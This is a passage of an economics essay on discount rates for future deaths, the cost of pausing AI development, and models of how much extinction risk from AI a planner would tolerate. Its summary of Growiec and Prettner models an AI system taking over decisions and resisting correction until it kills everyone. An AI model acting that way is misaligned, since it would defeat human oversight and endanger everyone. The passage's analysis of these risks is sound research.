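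Whether the victims share in the boom also matters much less for avoided deaths than for money. If η is 2 and the clerk's consumption grows by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 10 percent, losing $100 in 2046 hurts the clerk about 25 times as much as the average person. But a year of the clerk's life is worth 5.2 years of today's consumption, close to the 5.6 for someone who grows richer at the average rate.

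An analyst can badly undervalue the clerk's life by basing its value on what the clerk would pay and then discounting at the rate for average growth. In 2046 the clerk would value a life-year at about $560,000, compared with $15 million for the average person. Discounting the $560,000 at the average-growth rate of 21 percent gives 0.2 years of today's consumption. As with money losses, using a rate based on the clerk's own growth or applying a welfare weight corrects the error and brings the figure back to 5.2 years.

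### How economists measure the value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million.

Economists estimate the value of an avoided death mostly from wages. Employers have to pay roofers and loggers more than workers with similar skills in safer jobs. If an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 goes with $1,000 of extra pay, then 10,000 such workers together receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death. Other researchers ask people in surveys how much they would pay for safer roads or cleaner air. Neither method is very reliable. Workers may misjudge the danger, the people who mind it least tend to take the dangerous jobs, and survey respondents don't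 actually have to pay.

Death takes more years of life from a young person than from an old person. Cropper and Portney, two American economists, pointed out that studies of environmental rules often ignored this for diseases that develop slowly. If a chemical would kill a 40-year-old worker at 60, keeping the worker away from it saves fewer years than preventing the same worker from dying in an accident today. This is a reason to count fewer life-years, not to discount each one at a higher rate. It also doesn't apply to a sudden attack in 2046, which would kill people who are 40 at the time as well as people who are 40 now.

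In *Valuing Future Risks to Life*, Cropper and Sussman (1990) find that, in a standard model of how people save over a lifetime, individuals discount future risks to their own lives at the consumption rate of interest, the rate at which they trade spending now against spending later. They discount money at the same rate, so the result seems to contradict Ord. But the amount they discount is what they would pay at the later date, when they may be much richer. Someone who expected a boom would discount at 21 percent, but the amount discounted would be $15 million instead of today's $240,000, so the present value is again 5.6 years of today's consumption.

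### If the value of a life rises too slowly

In practice, analysts start with today's value of a statistical life and raise it as incomes grow. The income elasticity of that value, ε, is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by one percent. If income and consumption both grow at g, the value of preventing a death grows at εg. Subtracting this from the Ramsey rate gives the rate at which to discount deaths:

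ρ + ηg − εg = ρ + (η − ε)g

The growth term cancels if ε equals η. In Jones's utility function, ε is slightly higher than η because it equals η + 1/v, where v is the value of a life-year measured in years of consumption. With η at 2, ε is about 2.2 today and falls towards 2 as people get richer.

US agencies use much lower elasticities. The Department of Transportation assumes an ε of 1, and the Environmental Protection Agency has generally used 0.4 in its studies of air pollution. With an η of 2, either value restores much of the growth term, as the table shows for a life-year saved in 20 years.

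| Income elasticity (ε) | Discount rate for deaths, 2% growth | Present value, 2% growth | Discount rate for deaths, 10% growth | Present value, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (value never rises) | 5% | 2.2 years | 21% | 0.09 years |
| 0.4 | 4.2% | 2.6 years | 17% | 0.20 years |
| 1 | 3% | 3.3 years | 11% | 0.66 years |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9 years | 1% | 4.9 years |

A low ε and a high η are implausible together when growth is fast. Someone who assumed both could accept every step of the cancellation and still conclude that deaths in a boom count for little. But multiplying the future value of a life-year by future marginal utility gives the wellbeing in that year. With an ε of 1 and an η of 2, a year in the life of someone 7.4 times as rich as people today would contain 0.8 units of wellbeing, compared with 6 today. Someone who expects AI to make people better off can't also believe that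 the boom will cut the wellbeing in a year of life by more than four-fifths.

An analyst therefore has to change one of the two numbers. If she trusts the agencies' ε of 1, she has to use an η no higher than 1. Deaths then keep their weight, and the discount rate for money at 10 percent growth falls from 21 percent to 11. If she trusts an η of 1.5 or 2 instead, she has to raise the value of a life faster than the agencies do. The second choice seems easier to defend, because wage studies compare workers whose incomes differ by perhaps a factor of two or three and so are poor evidence about people who are seven times as rich.

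The agencies' actual discount rates create the opposite danger, because the 3 and 7 percent rates in Circular A-4 do not depend on growth forecasts. Suppose an agency with an ε of 1 raised its forecast of income growth to 10 percent a year. The value of a life would then grow faster than the agency discounted it. Saving someone in 2046 would count about four times as much as saving someone today at the 3 percent rate, and nearly twice as much at the 7 percent rate. Both results arise because the growth forecast is included in the value of a life but not in the discount rate, and neither reflects how much future lives matter.

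### Britain's lower discount rate for health

British practice has been much closer to Ord's position. In its discounting guidance of February 2026, HM Treasury told officials to discount effects on health and life at 1.5 percent a year instead of the standard 3.5 percent. The difference is the growth term, which the Treasury left out of the health rate because it judged that extra years of life do not bring less wellbeing as incomes rise. At these rates, 100 life-years gained 20 years from now count as 74 today, while £100 of other benefits counts as £50. The health rate fell to about 1.3 percent for effects more than 30 years away and to 1.1 percent for those more than 75 years away.

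Officials discounted quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) at the lower rate, then converted the total into pounds at today's price. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. Freeman and Groom show that this is equivalent to raising the price of a QALY by ηg every year and discounting at the standard rate, because the price increase cancels the ηg term in that rate.

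In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended the second method so that every department would use one rate. Some of the experts they consulted did not know whether the 1.5 percent rate in the old instructions applied only to QALYs or also to health-related sums of money. One survey respondent called it a significant error to ignore the income effect for health. Ignoring it would be an error only if the price of a QALY stayed the same as people got richer. As a default, Freeman and Groom would let the price rise by about 2 percent a year until someone has estimated how much more people will pay for health as their incomes grow.

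The government cut the standard rate to 3 percent in the autumn 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

At 2 percent growth, the two ways of treating health give almost the same answer, but they could diverge widely in a boom. A separate health rate doesn't depend on the growth forecast. With a single rate, officials have to update both the discount rate and the growth rate of the QALY price whenever the forecast changes. Suppose they put 10 percent growth into Freeman and Groom's version of the Ramsey rule, which uses an η of 1.25 and adjusts for risk. The standard discount rate would become 13.5 percent. If they forgot to change the default growth rate of 2 percent for the QALY price, a life-year in 2046 would count for only about a tenth as much as one today. If they raised that growth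 rate to 12.5 percent, to be consistent with the reasoning behind the default, a life-year in 2046 would count for about four-fifths as much.

### The argument that everyone would wait forever

The best-known case for discounting lives and money at the same rate comes from Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*. They note that the two rates must be equal if the money value of a life never changes. This agrees with the cancellation, since ε is then zero. But their main argument does not require putting a money value on lives.

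Suppose it costs $10 million to save a life, this year or any other, and invested money earns 5 percent a year. A health department with $100 million can save ten people now, or invest the money and save 10.5 people next year. If the department doesn't discount lives, it should wait. The same reasoning applies every year, so it never saves anyone. Discounting lives at 5 percent removes the gain from waiting.

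Keeler and Cretin include the condition that saving lives must not become harder too quickly, which can easily fail in a growing economy. Suppose a society spends on safety until saving one more life costs exactly what people would pay for it. As people get richer, they will pay for more expensive measures, so the cost of saving another life rises at about ηg a year. Money earns ρ + ηg, so the number of lives a postponed dollar can save grows only at ρ, and discounting lives at ρ is enough to remove the gain from waiting.

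If the cost rises more slowly than that, the department could save more people by investing first. That is a reason to spend later, but it doesn't make the people who would die in 2046 less important. The department can compare the two plans by counting the people each would save, giving every life the same weight apart from discounting at ρ. If it gave future lives less weight instead, it would also undervalue things it can only do now, such as keeping a dangerous chemical out of the groundwater.

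Health economists sometimes answer Keeler and Cretin differently. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026), Hayden Holmes says that people cannot trade, save or bank health as they can money. This is true of a patient's health, but Keeler and Cretin's argument requires only that a government can bank the money it would have spent on treating the patient.

### Investing now to save more people later

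An AI boom could make it look much better to invest money now and save lives later. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the Ramsey rule implies that capital earns 21 percent a year, so $10 million would grow to $667 million in 20 years. If saving a life still cost $10 million, that would save 67 people instead of one. After discounting for pure time preference, saving those 67 people would count as much as saving 55 today.

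For a charity that distributes mosquito nets, this is a serious argument, but it could fail. Investors might not earn 21 percent. AI might have cured malaria by 2046, leaving nobody for the charity to save, or the remaining deaths might be very expensive to prevent. A 10 percent chance that humanity is extinct by then makes little difference, since it lowers the expected number of deaths avoided from 55 to about 49.

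The argument fails when the spending is meant to prevent that extinction. If an AI system kills everyone in 2040, nobody will be alive to benefit from a fund that matures in 2046. Money can help only if someone spends it before the danger arrives. A government that knew the date could invest until shortly beforehand and then buy more safety research than it could afford now. But nobody knows the date, and some precautions take years to work.

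### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Some philosophers, called prioritarians, think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If people in 2046 are better off than people today, a prioritarian might give their deaths less weight. Growth would then affect the calculation again, even though the growth term has cancelled.

The effect of giving priority to the worse off depends on how far wellbeing can rise. In Jones's calibration, 20 years of 10 percent growth raises wellbeing only from 6 to 6.9 units a year, because the limit is 7. If a prioritarian gives each unit a weight inversely proportional to the person's wellbeing, a year of life in 2046 matters as much as a year today, because it contains 14 percent more wellbeing but each unit counts for proportionately less. The present value of the life-year is then 4.9 years of consumption instead of 5.6. If the weight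 is inversely proportional to the square of wellbeing, the present value is 4.3. The effect is larger if wellbeing has no limit. With an η of 1 and 30 percent growth, wellbeing doubles to 12 units a year, and the inverse-square weight reduces the present value from 9.8 to 2.5. That is still tens of thousands of times the value of 0.00003 obtained by discounting a life-year like a fixed sum of money.

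Many prioritarians would also judge how well off people are over their whole lives instead of in a single year. Someone who dies at 30 in a rich society has had about 200 units of wellbeing, compared with 480 for someone who reaches 80 at today's level of consumption. On that view, the person who dies young in the boom is worse off, and priority for the worse off is a reason to prevent that death.

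## Why a pause cannot be valued at one fixed discount rate

Unlike a defence against cyberattacks, a pause in AI development might delay or prevent the forecast boom. The pause would then change the discount rate an analyst needs to value it.

Suppose AI would raise consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and a government is considering a permanent ban. After 20 years, people would consume 7.4 times as much as today with AI and 1.5 times as much without it, so the ban would lower consumption in that year by 5.9 times today's level. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 21 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. The present value of that year's loss is 0.09 years of today's consumption at the 21 percent rate and 2.2 years at the 5 percent rate.

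Both rates give the wrong answer. Discounting at 21 percent values every lost dollar as if it would have gone to someone already 7.4 times as rich as people today, and discounting at 5 percent values every lost dollar as if it would have gone to someone only 1.5 times as rich. The first extra dollars actually do much more good than the last ones. With η at 2, we can measure wellbeing as −1/c, which is −0.67 without AI and −0.14 with it. After discounting for 20 years of pure time preference, the difference is worth 0.44 years of today's consumption. The 21 percent rate gives a fifth of that value, and the 5 percent rate gives five times as much. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, each method would be wrong by a factor of 270.

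The sound method is to work out people's wellbeing in every year on both paths, discount it only for pure time preference, and compare the totals:

value of the pause = Σ e^(−ρt) × [U(c_t with the pause) − U(c_t without it)] / U′(c_0)

Dividing by today's marginal utility, U′(c_0), expresses the answer in units of today's consumption. Growth affects the answer only through how much people consume on each path.

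### The precedent in climate policy

Economists faced the same problem in valuing large cuts in carbon emissions, which are meant to change the world's growth path. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, worked out how large the error from ordinary discounting can be. Ordinary discounting multiplies each gain in consumption by the marginal utility people would have without the project, which treats utility as linear in consumption. With η at 1, a project that raises consumption by 10 percent for a year looks about 5 percent more valuable than it is, and the error grows with the size of the project.

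Dietz and Hepburn then used Nordhaus's DICE model to evaluate a plan to stabilise carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million over 200 years. They set ρ at 1 percent and took growth from three paths: one without emission cuts, one with them, and a hypothetical one with neither cuts nor climate damage, which many earlier studies had used. With η at 0.5, discounting undervalued the plan by about 30 percent, or $25 trillion. With η at 1, the plan slightly raised total welfare, yet discounting along two of the three paths showed a net loss. They warn against trusting such small net benefits in a climate model, but the example shows that the method can get the sign wrong.

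Discounting can also give the wrong sign for the value of a much smaller project in a small economy. Building the Nam Theun II dam in Laos cost up to a tenth of the country's yearly consumption. Dietz and Hepburn found that with η between 3 and 3.75, discounting could give the wrong sign for the dam, depending on whether they took growth from the path with the dam or the one without it.

Stern and Nordhaus avoided this mistake because their models calculate welfare with and without a climate policy, but 62 of the 103 estimates of the damage from carbon emissions in a 2005 review used a discount rate that ignored the policy's effect on growth. *On discounting non-marginal policy decisions and cost-benefit analysis of climate-change policy* (2006) also recommends calculating welfare separately for each path, and averaging over the possible outcomes when the future is uncertain. An AI pause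 needs this treatment more than climate policy does, because it could change consumption several-fold rather than by a few percent.

### High discount rates and the gains from AI

The high discount rate that comes with a boom does not by itself weaken the case for a pause, because it applies to the pause's costs as well as its benefits. At 21 percent, preventing $100 of damage in 20 years is worth only $1.50 today, and so is $100 of income that the pause costs people in that year. An analyst who discounts AI's damage at 21 percent but its extra output at the British Treasury's 3 percent biases the result against the pause.

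A high discount rate gives more weight to earlier gains and losses. If growth is 10 percent throughout, $100 of damage in five years is worth $35 today, the same as $2,300 of extra income in 20 years. The high rate would therefore favour a pause that prevented early attacks but reduced later income, and count against one that sacrificed income soon to prevent damage much later.

### Losses too large for the marginal rule

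Ordinary discounting also fails for a catastrophe big enough to make rich people poor. Suppose that after 20 years of 10 percent growth, a disaster destroys 95 percent of consumption for a year. Consumption would fall from 7.4 times today's level to about a third of today's level. Discounting the loss at 21 percent gives a present value of 0.11 years of today's consumption. Comparing wellbeing before and after the disaster gives 2.1 years, 20 times as much.

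With η at 2, the correct welfare loss equals the marginal estimate divided by the fraction of consumption that survives. This raises the estimate by 5 percent for a 5 percent loss of consumption and doubles it for a 50 percent loss. For a 95 percent loss, the correct figure is 3 times the marginal estimate if η is 1 and 210 times if η is 3. A high η therefore makes small losses in a boom almost irrelevant and a collapse extremely bad.

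These numbers should be treated with caution. In Jones's calibration, wellbeing (7 − 1/c) reaches zero at a seventh of today's average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, the formula treats life as worse than death, although billions of people live on less and want to go on living.

Extinction leaves no survivors whose marginal utility we could use to value the loss. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* distinguishes a fall in consumption, which takes away part of people's wellbeing, from death, which takes away all of it. The loss from extinction is therefore the total wellbeing that people would otherwise have had.

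*Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that precautions against several catastrophes may not all be worth taking together, even if each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. A government weighing a pause should therefore consider it together with its plans for pandemics and nuclear war.

### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs, and each year carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Today, a life-year is worth six years of consumption, so a 1 percent risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, that value rises, and they should stop running the AI when a life-year is worth ten years of consumption.

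With η at 1, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, its cost is 12 percent of consumption and they should never start, whatever η is. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations.

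His second model avoids guessing the risk. Society chooses once between ordinary growth of 2 percent and AI-driven growth of 10 percent. If it chooses AI, there is an immediate chance that everyone dies. The tolerated risk is the highest probability of extinction at which total welfare is still at least as high with AI as without it. When η is above 1, welfare per person alive today is

W = ū/D − 1 / [(η − 1) × (D + (η − 1)g)]

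where D = ρ − b + m

The constant ū is the upper limit on wellbeing in a year, m is the yearly death rate, b is the birth rate, and D is the effective rate at which the model discounts wellbeing. Deaths raise D because they leave fewer people to enjoy the future, and births lower it because they add people. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives the same pattern for the summed wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, with a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate.

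Jones sets pure time preference net of births (ρ − b) at 1 percent and mortality at 1 percent, so D is 2 percent. This value fits two different moral views. The planner might care only about people alive today and have a ρ of 1 percent, or might give future generations equal weight except for discounting at a ρ of 2 percent, in a population where births replace deaths.

When η is 2, ū is 7. Total welfare is then 325 years of today's consumption if growth is 2 percent and 341.7 years if growth is 10 percent. The tolerated risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The table shows Jones's results for three values of η, including cases in which AI also halves mortality.

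| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

A single figure for humanity hides disagreement between rich and poor, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. By the same formula with η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would tolerate a risk of 10 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would tolerate only 2.4 percent.

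*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that models of this kind use one parameter, η, for both people's willingness to shift consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction. None of the evidence on η involves extinction, so the gap between 35 and 4.9 percent depends on extending that evidence to a choice nobody has faced.

### The ceiling on wellbeing

In the infinite-consumption case, AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. The tolerated risk barely rises when η is 2, because people already have 6 of a possible 7 units of wellbeing a year. If consumption would otherwise never grow, infinite wealth would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14.3 percent. But ordinary growth would provide half of the possible gain anyway, which reduces the tolerated risk to 7.1 percent.

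If η is 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite wellbeing, so the model implies that any chance of extinction short of certainty is worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses an η above 1. The result counts against using log utility for such extreme cases, but it is not evidence about how money affects wellbeing at ordinary incomes.

In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said of 10 percent growth "that would be just as good as a singularity", by which he meant infinite growth. This is nearly true in the model if η is 2 or 3. Near log utility (η near 1), the tolerated risk is 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for infinite consumption, so the speed of the boom matters a great deal.

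### Longer lives and lower discounting

When η is 2, halving mortality raises the tolerated extinction risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. The lower death rate reduces D in the formula from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the first term, ū/D, from 350 to 467 years of today's consumption. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units because both change people's chances of being alive.

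The meaning of the 29 percent depends on the moral view behind D. If only people alive today count, they are accepting one risk of death to reduce another, and the trade makes sense for them. If future generations count too, the increase in tolerated risk from 4.9 percent comes entirely from a larger population, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths therefore mean more people. If births fell enough to keep the population the same, the tolerated risk would return to 4.9 percent, since total welfare doesn't depend on whether two people live 100 years each or one person lives 200.

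Jones also gives the future more weight by lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, this lowers the tolerated extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality doesn't change. Extinction would destroy a longer and more valuable future, while the ceiling on utility still limits the benefit of AI. But if AI halves mortality, the same change raises the tolerated risk from 30 to 91 percent.

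The jump to 91 percent comes from a very small value of D. Lower mortality reduces D from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth 11 times as much. Half of that value then lies more than 1,380 years in the future. If births stayed at 1 percent a year and deaths at 0.5 percent, the population would by then be about a thousand times today's. The 91 percent is credible only if AI would keep the population growing for that long.

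With Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent and a constant population, D is 0.1 percent. At 10 percent growth and an η of 2, the tolerated risk falls to 0.5 percent, a tenth of Jones's figure. But with log utility it rises from 36 to 75 percent, because the gains from centuries of faster growth have no limit. A low rate of pure time preference therefore strengthens the case against a dangerous AI only if wellbeing has a ceiling or grows slowly with wealth.

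### What a one-year delay would cost

Jones's model compares launching AI immediately with never launching it. He doesn't calculate the cost of a delay, so the figures below are a new calculation from his inputs. In the calculation, consumption grows by 2 percent for one more year and by 10 percent a year after that. AI doesn't change mortality, and D is 2 percent.

| η | Total gain from AI, in years of today's consumption | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
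|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 200 | 4.0 | 0.72 percentage points |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.65 | 0.19 points |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.11 points |

With η at 2, a year's delay loses about 4 percent of the gain from AI. Half of this loss is due to the effective discount rate, and the other half to ordinary growth during the delay, which slightly reduces what AI can add. The full gain is worth 16.7 years of today's consumption, so the delay loses about 0.65 years' worth, or about $26,000 per person. With log utility, ordinary growth doesn't reduce the gain, so the delay loses only 2 percent. But the gain is 12 times as large, so the loss is $158,000 per person.

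With η at 2, a future with AI is worth about 342 years of today's consumption. Reducing the chance of losing that future by 0.19 percentage points is therefore worth 0.65 years of today's consumption, enough to offset the loss from the delay. To justify the delay, someone who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction would need to believe that a year of extra safety work could remove roughly a tenth of that risk.

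This break-even point assumes a small initial risk and, like Jones's model, treats any extinction as immediate. If AI would kill everyone at launch, a delay also gives everyone another year of life. With η at 2, the cut in risk needed is then about 0.10 percentage points if the initial risk is 5 percent, and no cut is needed if it is about 10 percent. At initial risks above 4.9 percent, however, a permanent ban is better in the model than an immediate launch.

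Faster growth increases the loss from delay, but the ceiling limits the effect. If AI brought 30 percent growth, the loss from a year's delay would be 0.86 years of consumption with η at 2, and cutting risk by 0.25 percentage points would justify the delay. With log utility, the loss would be 13.9 years of consumption, and risk would have to fall by 1.3 percentage points.

Giving the future more weight makes a delay much easier to justify. With D at 0.1 percent and η at 2, the loss from the delay rises only from 0.65 to 0.78 years, but the value of the future rises twentyfold, so a cut in risk of about a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to justify the delay.

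The next table compares these costs with the costs that fixed discount rates would give when η is 2. When D replaces ρ, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 22 percent with AI and 6 percent without it.

| Length of the delay | Cost from comparing wellbeing | Cost at a fixed 22% | Cost at a fixed 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.65 years | 0.60 years | infinite |
| Ten years | 5.5 years | 2.9 years | infinite |
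| Permanent | 16.7 years | 3.3 years | infinite |

The 22 percent rate works fairly well for a one-year pause, which lowers later consumption by less than 8 percent. But it gives only about half the true cost of a ten-year pause and a fifth of the cost of a permanent one. The 6 percent rate doesn't work even for the shortest pause, because the postponed income grows by 10 percent a year, faster than the analyst discounts it. Neither rate can be used to value the extinction that the pause might prevent.

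### Delayed medicine and other omissions

The most important omission is that a pause could delay medical progress. Suppose AI would halve mortality as soon as it was launched. In a country of 340 million people, a year's delay would then lead to about 1.7 million extra deaths. With η at 2, the cost of the delay rises from 0.65 to 2.9 years of today's consumption, and the cut in extinction risk needed to justify it rises from 0.19 to 0.64 percentage points. Most of the case against a short pause is then about delayed medical progress rather than delayed income. The strength of that case depends on how quickly AI would reduce deaths and on whether a pause would also stop the narrower systems that design drugs.

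The calculation also assumes that growth jumps to 10 percent on the day of launch. A slow start is more likely given Jones's later argument about weak links. If the boom began ten years after launch, a year's delay would lose 0.44 years of consumption instead of 0.65, and a 0.13-point cut in risk would justify the delay.

A year's pause might also postpone the boom by less than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, developers can pass later milestones faster once they resume. If this halved the postponement, the cost in lost income would roughly halve. But the faster catch-up could increase the danger if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of development.

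Governments might reduce the risk without any delay by paying for safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) analyses this option separately. If the same research would happen without a pause, the pause should be credited only with the extra risk it removes.

Finally, Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since either gives each person a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends everything humanity might have gone on to do. On that view, even smaller cuts in extinction risk would justify a year's delay.

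## Discount rates in studies of whether to build risky AI and what to spend on safety

An analyst who compares people's wellbeing with and without AI doesn't need a discount rate for money, but must still choose a rate of pure time preference (ρ). Economists studying whether to build dangerous AI have used values of ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent a year, and the extinction risk that is acceptable in their models ranges from far below 1 percent to almost 90 percent. Differences in ρ explain only part of that range.

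### A tolerated risk of 0.28 percent

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, tries the whole range of rates. It asks what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. As long as people make the important decisions, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If an AI system takes over those decisions, growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent. The takeover kills everyone immediately if the system's goals are wrong from the start. If the goals are right at first but the system resists correction when circumstances change, it kills everyone later. The total probability of extinction is

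p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong, and p₄ the chance that it resists correction. If each is one half, the total probability is 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner's preferred case has a ρ of 3 percent, an η of 1.5 and AI growth of 30 percent. They call 3 percent moderate and the range from 0.2 to 5 percent realistic and historically justified, but they don't derive the rate or the range from ethics or market returns. Their 3 percent is twice Nordhaus's ρ and six times the median in the 2018 survey of economists. It is also net of population growth, so if the planner adds up everyone's wellbeing and the population grows by 1 percent a year, it requires a ρ of 4 percent before subtracting population growth.

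A constant risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids, would raise the rate, but the model treats the risk from AI as a separate probability. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the same two economists argue that people who face extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to prevent it. Estimating ρ from the behaviour of people who expect a catastrophe would therefore weaken the case for preventing it.

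In the preferred case, the planner tolerates a 0.0028 (0.28 percent) probability of immediate extinction. One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but the later discussion has the right figure. The table shows how the tolerated risk changes with ρ and η when AI growth is 30 percent.

| η | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
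| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

### Why a patient planner can be more or less cautious

Lowering ρ from 3 to 0.2 percent nearly doubles the tolerated risk when η is 1, but cuts it by about 70 percent when η is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner comment that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, which holds in their results when η is 1 but not when it is 1.5, the value they prefer.

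The same reversal occurs in Jones's model. With an η of 1, the gap in wellbeing between the two paths widens forever, so patience makes the gamble more attractive. If v is the value of a life-year today, measured in years of consumption, total welfare on a path with growth g is

W = v/ρ + g/ρ²

The tolerated risk is the fraction of welfare on the AI path that the planner would lose by choosing ordinary growth instead:

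(g_AI − g) / (g_AI + ρv)

As ρ approaches zero, this approaches 1 − g/g_AI, which is 94 percent when g is 1.75 percent and g_AI is 30 percent. A planner who cares about all future years almost equally would accept nearly any gamble that could make wellbeing rise 17 times as fast forever.

With an η of 1.5, AI takes people close to the upper limit on wellbeing within a few decades, but ordinary growth does the same within a few centuries. A lower ρ therefore mostly adds weight to years that would be nearly as good without AI and that extinction would destroy.

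### When total welfare is infinite

Growiec and Prettner also try an η of 0.7. For most combinations of ρ and growth, the planner should then build AI at any risk of extinction short of certainty. When ρ is 0.2 percent, the tolerated risk is undefined.

The trouble comes from adding up wellbeing over an endless future. If η is below 1, wellbeing eventually grows at a rate of (1 − η)g, so the total is finite only if the planner discounts it faster than that:

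ρ > (1 − η)g

Adding ηg to both sides turns this into ρ + ηg > g, which means the Ramsey discount rate has to exceed the growth rate. If η is 1 or more, any ρ above zero is enough.

With an η of 0.7 and growth of 30 percent, the future has finite value only if ρ exceeds 9 percent, which is more than any rate Growiec and Prettner use. With ordinary growth of 1.75 percent, ρ need only exceed 0.525 percent. At a ρ of 1 percent, only the future with AI has infinite value. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that future is infinitely valuable, so in the model the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 100 percent. At a ρ of 0.2 percent, both futures have infinite value and can't be compared in the model.

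The advice reverses if AI is certain to kill everyone, but only on a known date. The future with AI then has finite value, however distant the date. If ρ is 0.2 percent, the future without AI still has infinite value, so the planner should never build AI. The same holds at any η if ρ is exactly zero, because an endless future is then always worth more than one that ends.

These verdicts depend on growth continuing forever. A century of 30 percent growth would multiply consumption by about ten trillion, and it is hard to believe that such growth could last another century. If growth later fell back to a rate that satisfied the condition, total welfare would be finite and the tolerated risk would again be an ordinary number, though it would still depend heavily on how long the boom lasted. The problem also arises at ordinary values of η. The 2023 version of Nordhaus's DICE model has an η of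 0.95, so with permanent growth of 30 percent, welfare is infinite unless ρ exceeds 1.5 percent.

### What a year of life is worth in the model

The drop in tolerated risk from 45 percent to 0.28 percent when η rises from 1 to 1.5 is suspiciously large. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones's first study of AI and extinction, raising η from about 1 to 2 reduced the tolerated risk only from 35 percent to 4.9 percent.

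The difference comes from the level of wellbeing, which each study sets in its own way. Jones starts from what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* measures consumption in multiples of subsistence and gives life at subsistence a wellbeing of zero:

U(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Dividing by marginal utility and by consumption gives the value of a life-year in years of consumption:

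v = (c₀^(η−1) − 1) / (η − 1)

This makes v depend on starting consumption, c₀, and on η. The tolerated risks in the table fit a c₀ of about 47,000 times subsistence. At that level, a life-year is worth 432 years of consumption if η is 1.5. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. If η is 2, a life-year is worth almost $1.9 billion to the same person.

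People do not behave as if a year of life were worth that much. A worker who valued it at $17 million and had 40 years left would demand about $69,000 a year to accept an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, but wage studies suggest that workers demand about $1,000. The input of 47,000 appears to be an American's yearly consumption in dollars, which would be the right input only if a person could survive on a dollar a year.

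A life-year is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration, if η is 1.5 and people start at 16 times subsistence, which puts subsistence at about $2,500 a year. With ρ, η and both growth rates unchanged, the planner tolerates a risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The next table repeats the comparison for other values of η. Its last two columns keep the value of a life-year at six years of consumption.

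| η | Value of a life-year in the paper | Tolerated risk in the paper, ρ = 0.2% | Tolerated risk in the paper, ρ = 3% | Life-year worth six years, ρ = 0.2% | Life-year worth six years, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 88% | 45% | 91% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 years | 0.08% | 0.28% | 4.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0012% | 1.4% | 7.8% |

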